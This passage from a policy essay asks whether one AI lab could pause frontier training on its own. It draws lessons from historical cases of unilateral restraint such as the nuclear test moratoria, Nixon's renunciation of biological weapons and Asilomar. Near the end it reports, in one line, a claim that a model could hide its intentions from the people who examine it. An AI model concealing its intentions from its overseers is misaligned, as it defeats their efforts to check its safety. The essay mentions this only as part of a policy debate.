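A single lab has more reason to worry about losing investors than the industry does, because they can move their money to its rivals. It also has to pay for its chips during the pause. Its best reply is to use them for other work. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research from 64% of computing to 19% raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51% and the share for other research from 4% to 11%. If customers want the extra capacity, the lab can earn more during the pause than before it. A published end date also lets investors work out the most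 they could lose.

Researchers may be harder to keep than investors. California does not let employers stop their staff from joining a competitor, so a capability researcher bored with alignment work can take the lab's latest ideas to a rival within days. If enough researchers left, they would speed up the labs the pause was meant to slow. Few people would change jobs over a six-week interruption, though, and some would stay because the lab had paused. This risk is much greater with an open-ended pause, which is another reason to start with a short one.

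### Starting again

When the lab resumes, it will have weeks of untested ideas and a strong incentive to hurry. If it makes up half the lost time after a six-week pause, its next model will be delayed by only three weeks, and the lab will have developed it faster than it otherwise would have, with less time to examine each step. If rivals had paused too, all the labs would be hurrying at the same time.

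The lab can limit this by setting the terms of its return before it stops. It could promise that its first run will be no larger than the one it postponed, and that it will restore capability research to 50% of its computing rather than 64%. These limits would put it at some disadvantage after a failed trial, so it might keep them for only as long as the pause had lasted.

A failed trial could also do political damage. Opponents would cite it as proof that pauses do not work, and politicians might believe them. How much it proves depends on how likely a willing rival was to respond in time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival is willing to follow, and a 40% chance that a willing rival would do so during the trial. If the rival does not follow, the chance that it is willing falls only to about 20%. If a willing rival had a 90% chance of responding in time, it falls to about 4%. A short,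 vague or poorly verified pause that nobody answers is therefore weak evidence about any other pause.

### What the lab would have to publish

A rival can respond only if it knows what it would be responding to. Before or on the day it stops, the lab would have to publish:

1. The evidence that made it stop, in enough detail for other labs to look for the same problem in their own models.
2. The training runs, kinds of research and uses of in-house models that will stop, and the work that will continue.
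3. Its division of computing power before the pause and a new one every few weeks, with the name of the auditor who checks them and can report a breach without its permission.
4. The date on which it will decide whether to resume, late enough for a rival's board to act first.
5. Which rivals have to respond, what each would have to stop, and what evidence would count.
6. The limits on its own training after it resumes.

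The lab should draft the fifth item with particular care. To limit the antitrust risk, it should present its conditions as its own criteria for resuming. It should also leave room for a partial response. If Google halved its capability research but kept training, a lab that had asked for a complete stop would have to count that as a failure and return to full speed. The lab could instead announce beforehand that it will resume at the pace of the fastest rival whose figures an auditor has checked, and that it will treat any rival that publishes no figures as racing.

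## When states and scientists stopped first

Irving's conditional pause works only if rivals respond to it, and no AI lab has tried one. But governments and scientists have stopped first several times, and historians have studied what their rivals did next.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and limited American work on germs to defence, such as vaccines. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted laboratory.

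Other countries followed within three years, at least on paper. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons before Nixon's announcement, but the Soviet government had insisted on a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. It accepted a separate ban in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) conclude that Nixon's decision helped build momentum for the convention.

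The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union soon broke it. From about 1973 it secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. America's openness had not reassured the Soviet military. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for American studies, later said that the military would not have believed the United States whatever it did to prove its case.

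Nixon could tolerate cheating by other countries because the United States gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. His science advisers thought the weapons were slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI lab that stops gives up its main product and has no comparable substitute. It would also have trouble checking on its rivals, because AI chips, like the equipment that grows germs for vaccines, have both permitted and forbidden uses.

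### Nuclear tests

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. The three countries rushed through many more tests before the moratorium took hold that November. It lasted almost three years. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) attributes its weakening to doubts about detecting violations, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

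France had not joined the moratorium on nuclear testing, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared many of them while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did. An AI lab could likewise use a pause to prepare its next training runs.

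Underground tests were the hardest to check. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from their fallout, but small underground ones looked much like earthquakes. The former US diplomat Goodby recounts that Soviet scientists agreed on a monitoring system in technical talks that President Eisenhower proposed in 1958, but the governments could not agree on inspections. By early 1963, according to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, their positions on a complete ban differed only in the number of inspections a year, with the Soviet Union offering three and the United States wanting seven.

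President Kennedy got around this dispute on 10 June 1963 by stopping only the tests that others could easily see. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within ten days the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within seven weeks they and Britain completed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, lists further steps that each side took in the following months without detailed negotiation, including cuts in military spending and in the production of material for bombs.

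The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says that Kennedy's halt quickly led to the treaty. The halt probably helped, but Kennedy announced in the same speech that negotiators would soon meet in Moscow, so the talks did not depend on the Soviet response. The halt also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could continue testing underground. It carried out about 700 more underground tests after the treaty. France and China refused to sign the treaty.

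A lab could follow Kennedy's example by stopping the work that outsiders can check most easily, such as very large training runs. But its researchers might then move to work that is harder to see, much as Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push labs towards reinforcement learning.

### Osgood's plan for first steps

A year before Kennedy's speech, the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for this kind of thaw. He thought threats drive an arms race because each one provokes another, and that one side could reverse the process with a series of small conciliatory acts. He called the strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

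Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes Osgood's six rules:

1. Take larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
2. Vary the steps across fields such as science, trade and disarmament.
3. Do not let the opponent predict the next step before you announce it.
4. Be sincere, because both allies and enemies will notice if you are not.
5. Announce each step before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to reciprocate.
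6. Continue for a considerable time even if the other side does not respond.

Osgood's own examples were modest. In *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report on his advice to a student peace group, he suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases. He also suggested making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

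Irving's plan breaks the sixth rule because his lab resumes training if its rivals do not follow. It also fails a stricter test in *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 article that counts a first step as genuine only if it comes with no demand for a response. A lab following Osgood would instead start with a restriction it could keep indefinitely. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is small enough to serve as one. Anthropic could turn it into GRIT by promising to keep it whatever happens and to extend it to 30 days once a rival adopts its own 14-day wait.

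Kennedy's thaw looks like a success for GRIT, and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed it as an experiment in such a strategy. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT when Kennedy gave the speech and that Kennedy had planned no further initiatives at that point. Etzioni found that the thaw stalled in the autumn partly because of its own success. The Soviet Union began to offer steps of its own, which Washington had to match or be blamed for ending the improvement. West Germany also objected, and an election was approaching.

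In the 1970s the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested Osgood's ideas in prisoner's dilemma games. Players cooperated more with an opponent that announced conciliatory moves and then made them than with one that copied their previous move. The players were individuals playing for small stakes, so the results are only weak evidence about superpowers or companies.

### Gorbachev's unanswered halt

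In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, and he renewed the halt several times. The United States kept testing, carrying out more than 20 tests during the 19 months the halt lasted. The Soviet Union then resumed testing.

President Reagan's government had several reasons not to follow. It was developing new nuclear weapons and wanted to test them. Reagan thought that the Soviet Union had already completed its tests and that a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Gorbachev informed Reagan only a day before telling the world, which made the offer look like propaganda. American officials also remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again", according to Jack Matlock, later the US ambassador in Moscow.

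Bidgood and Revill cite research finding that Gorbachev's persistence reduced Western distrust and improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public and its allies. It also helped revive talks on testing, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. This response took years, so a lab that stops for six weeks cannot count on a similar one.

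If a lab pauses when it has just finished a large training run and its rival is about to start one, the rival will suspect a trick, as Reagan did with Gorbachev's pause. Some LessWrong readers had the same suspicion about Anthropic's delay. Bidgood and Revill recommend taking a first step when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation. For AI labs, a good time would be soon after each has released a new flagship model.

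### Nuclear arsenals in 1991

The fastest response to unilateral restraint came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range ones from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but was ready to go ahead without it. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Bush promised further cuts in January 1992, and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, did the same the next day.

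The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, estimates that Washington and Moscow withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons from service, in the deepest cuts to nuclear arsenals so far. Their promises were not legally binding and included no inspections, so nobody could be sure that either side kept all of them.

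Both governments had reasons to want these cuts anyway. A failed coup in Moscow in August had made Washington worry about who controlled Soviet weapons. Bush also needed to reduce a budget deficit of about $200 billion, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, found that Moscow's reasons for responding were similar to Washington's reasons for starting. Neither side was still carrying out a large nuclear build-up.

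Like the two governments, the leaders of AI labs say they fear the same disaster as their rivals. But the 1991 cuts saved the governments money, while a lab that stops training loses future sales.

AI labs would also increase the antitrust risk if they privately warned a rival before acting, as Bush did. He sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then discussed the plan with him by telephone before announcing it on television. Bidgood and Revill recommend such private warnings because they make a first step look less like propaganda.

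### Genetic engineering

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned to object that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed putting the DNA into bacteria, but his laboratory still joined the virus's DNA to other DNA in a test tube.

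Research in the field continued despite Berg's decision. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to put foreign genes into bacteria, using genes they considered less dangerous, and many laboratories could soon do similar work. In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

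Nobody is known to have broken this moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded. It later loosened them as experiments suggested the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

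No inspectors enforced the moratorium, but a biologist who broke it would have gained little by keeping the results secret, because scientists earn credit by publishing. A leading AI lab, however, can profit from a method for years without publishing it. The biologists also paused only some experiments, for only seven months, before anyone was selling a product made with the technique.

Compliance became harder once a product seemed close. Genentech, the first major company based on the technique, was founded in 1976. Early the next year, a university team in San Francisco was racing to copy the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the resulting bacteria and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

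At Asilomar, as in the July 2026 statement by AI lab employees, the people doing the work warned about its risks. But the 1974 letter asked scientists to stop immediately, while the 2026 statement asked a government to prepare for a later slowdown. Several of the scientists who wrote the letter could also have done the experiments themselves. Berg's decision to halt his own experiment is mixed evidence for stopping alone, because the field kept moving after he stopped, and the wider halt came only after leading scientists called for one together.

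### How AI labs compare

The table compares AI labs with the cases in which someone stopped first.

| Who stopped | What they gave up | Rivals that mattered | Could outsiders check? | Money at stake | Speed of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons of little military value | Mainly one | Hardly at all | Little | Moderate |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1958 | New weapon designs | Two, then France | Yes in the atmosphere, poorly underground | Little | Fast |
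| United States, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Little, since it could test underground | Mainly one | Yes | Little | Fast |
| United States, short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Many weapons it needed less | One | Only partly | Cuts saved money | Levelling off |
| Biologists, some gene experiments, 1974 | Seven months of some research | Many laboratories | Mostly through publication | Little at first | Fast |
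| An AI lab, 2026 | Work on its next main product | A handful | Poorly without access | Very large | Very fast and accelerating |

Rivals matched restraint most quickly when it required little sacrifice, as in 1963, or when they already wanted it, as in 1991. When testing mattered more to military plans, the 1958 moratorium collapsed and Reagan refused to join Gorbachev's. These cases suggest that a rival is more likely to match a short delay or a waiting period than a complete stop. But researchers have mostly studied famous initiatives, and unanswered ones are easier to forget, so the cases probably make first steps look more successful than they usually are.

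Verification had more effect on whether rivals kept their commitments than on whether they made them. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that had no provision for inspections, then violated it for nearly twenty years. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States is known to have deliberately broken the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each country could detect if the other carried them out. A lab that slows down and wants rivals to reciprocate honestly should therefore ask them for commitments an auditor can check.

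Whether a moratorium holds seems to depend less on the number of rivals than on who can stay outside it. The biologists' moratorium held among many laboratories because most depended on the same journals and a few public funders. The testing moratorium involved only three governments, but tests by France, which had not joined, gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume. A pause among American AI labs would face a similar problem if a Chinese developer close to the frontier carried on.

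The speed of AI progress is a further disadvantage. Bidgood and Revill suggest that first steps may work better once development of a weapon has levelled off, but AI progress was still accelerating in late 2026. Waiting for it to level off would defeat the purpose of a slowdown, which is to give labs time to make AI safe before it becomes much more capable.

### Whether AI is harder to restrain than nuclear arms

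One expert told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that getting companies and countries to slow down AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) gives two reasons. An expert named Enriquez said that companies as well as states would have to agree. The article also argues that countries compete over AI mainly for growth and jobs, whereas the nuclear race was about military power.

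The economic reason is the stronger one, because a better AI model can bring in billions of dollars while a bomb in storage earns nothing. McDonnell found that nuclear cooperation is more likely to last when neither side focuses on relative gains, when leaders look far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. AI labs do badly on all three, since their sales depend partly on being better than their rivals, their investors watch short-term results, and outsiders cannot see most of their training.

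Restraint can also be easier when companies are involved. No authority could order the United States or the Soviet Union to stop testing, but a government can order its own companies to stop training. Governments can also monitor frontier training, because it needs enormous data centres full of chips from a few suppliers. These advantages would help a government enforce a pause much more than they would help one lab persuade another to stop.

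### When a temporary halt becomes permanent

Some critics worry more that a pause will never end than that it will fail. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from the 2023 debate, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. They might ban it outright, regulate it so heavily that nobody could build it, or extend a pause meant to be short. The essay's example of an extended pause is Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then decided to close all its reactors.

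The essay gives two reasons why AI might follow the same path. It may be impossible to prove that a new model is safe, because a model could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. People may also be reluctant to end a long pause for fear of a sudden jump in capability.

The historical cases give this worry only modest support. The essay itself lists the 1974 moratorium on gene experiments among those that were quickly lifted, along with a US halt to funding for some research on dangerous viruses, which lasted from 2014 to 2017. It counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became permanent, but that moratorium collapsed in 1961, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. Germany is a better example, though its parliament had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima.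 The three-month suspension returned the country to an older policy that many voters supported.

Bans on human cloning have lasted longer, but few people want to clone a human. Companies, governments and more than a billion users want better AI, so the pressure to lift a ban on developing it would be much stronger. The essay also argues that training will become so cheap that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. That would be a terrible consequence of a permanent ban, but the need for such enforcement also makes governments unlikely to maintain a ban merely out of habit.

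This risk is even smaller when a single lab stops. If rivals carry on regardless, as the standard reply assumes, one lab could halt the technology for good only by persuading governments to impose a wider pause. It could then ask them to follow the example of Asilomar, where scientists ended a general halt by agreeing on the precautions each kind of experiment would need to resume.
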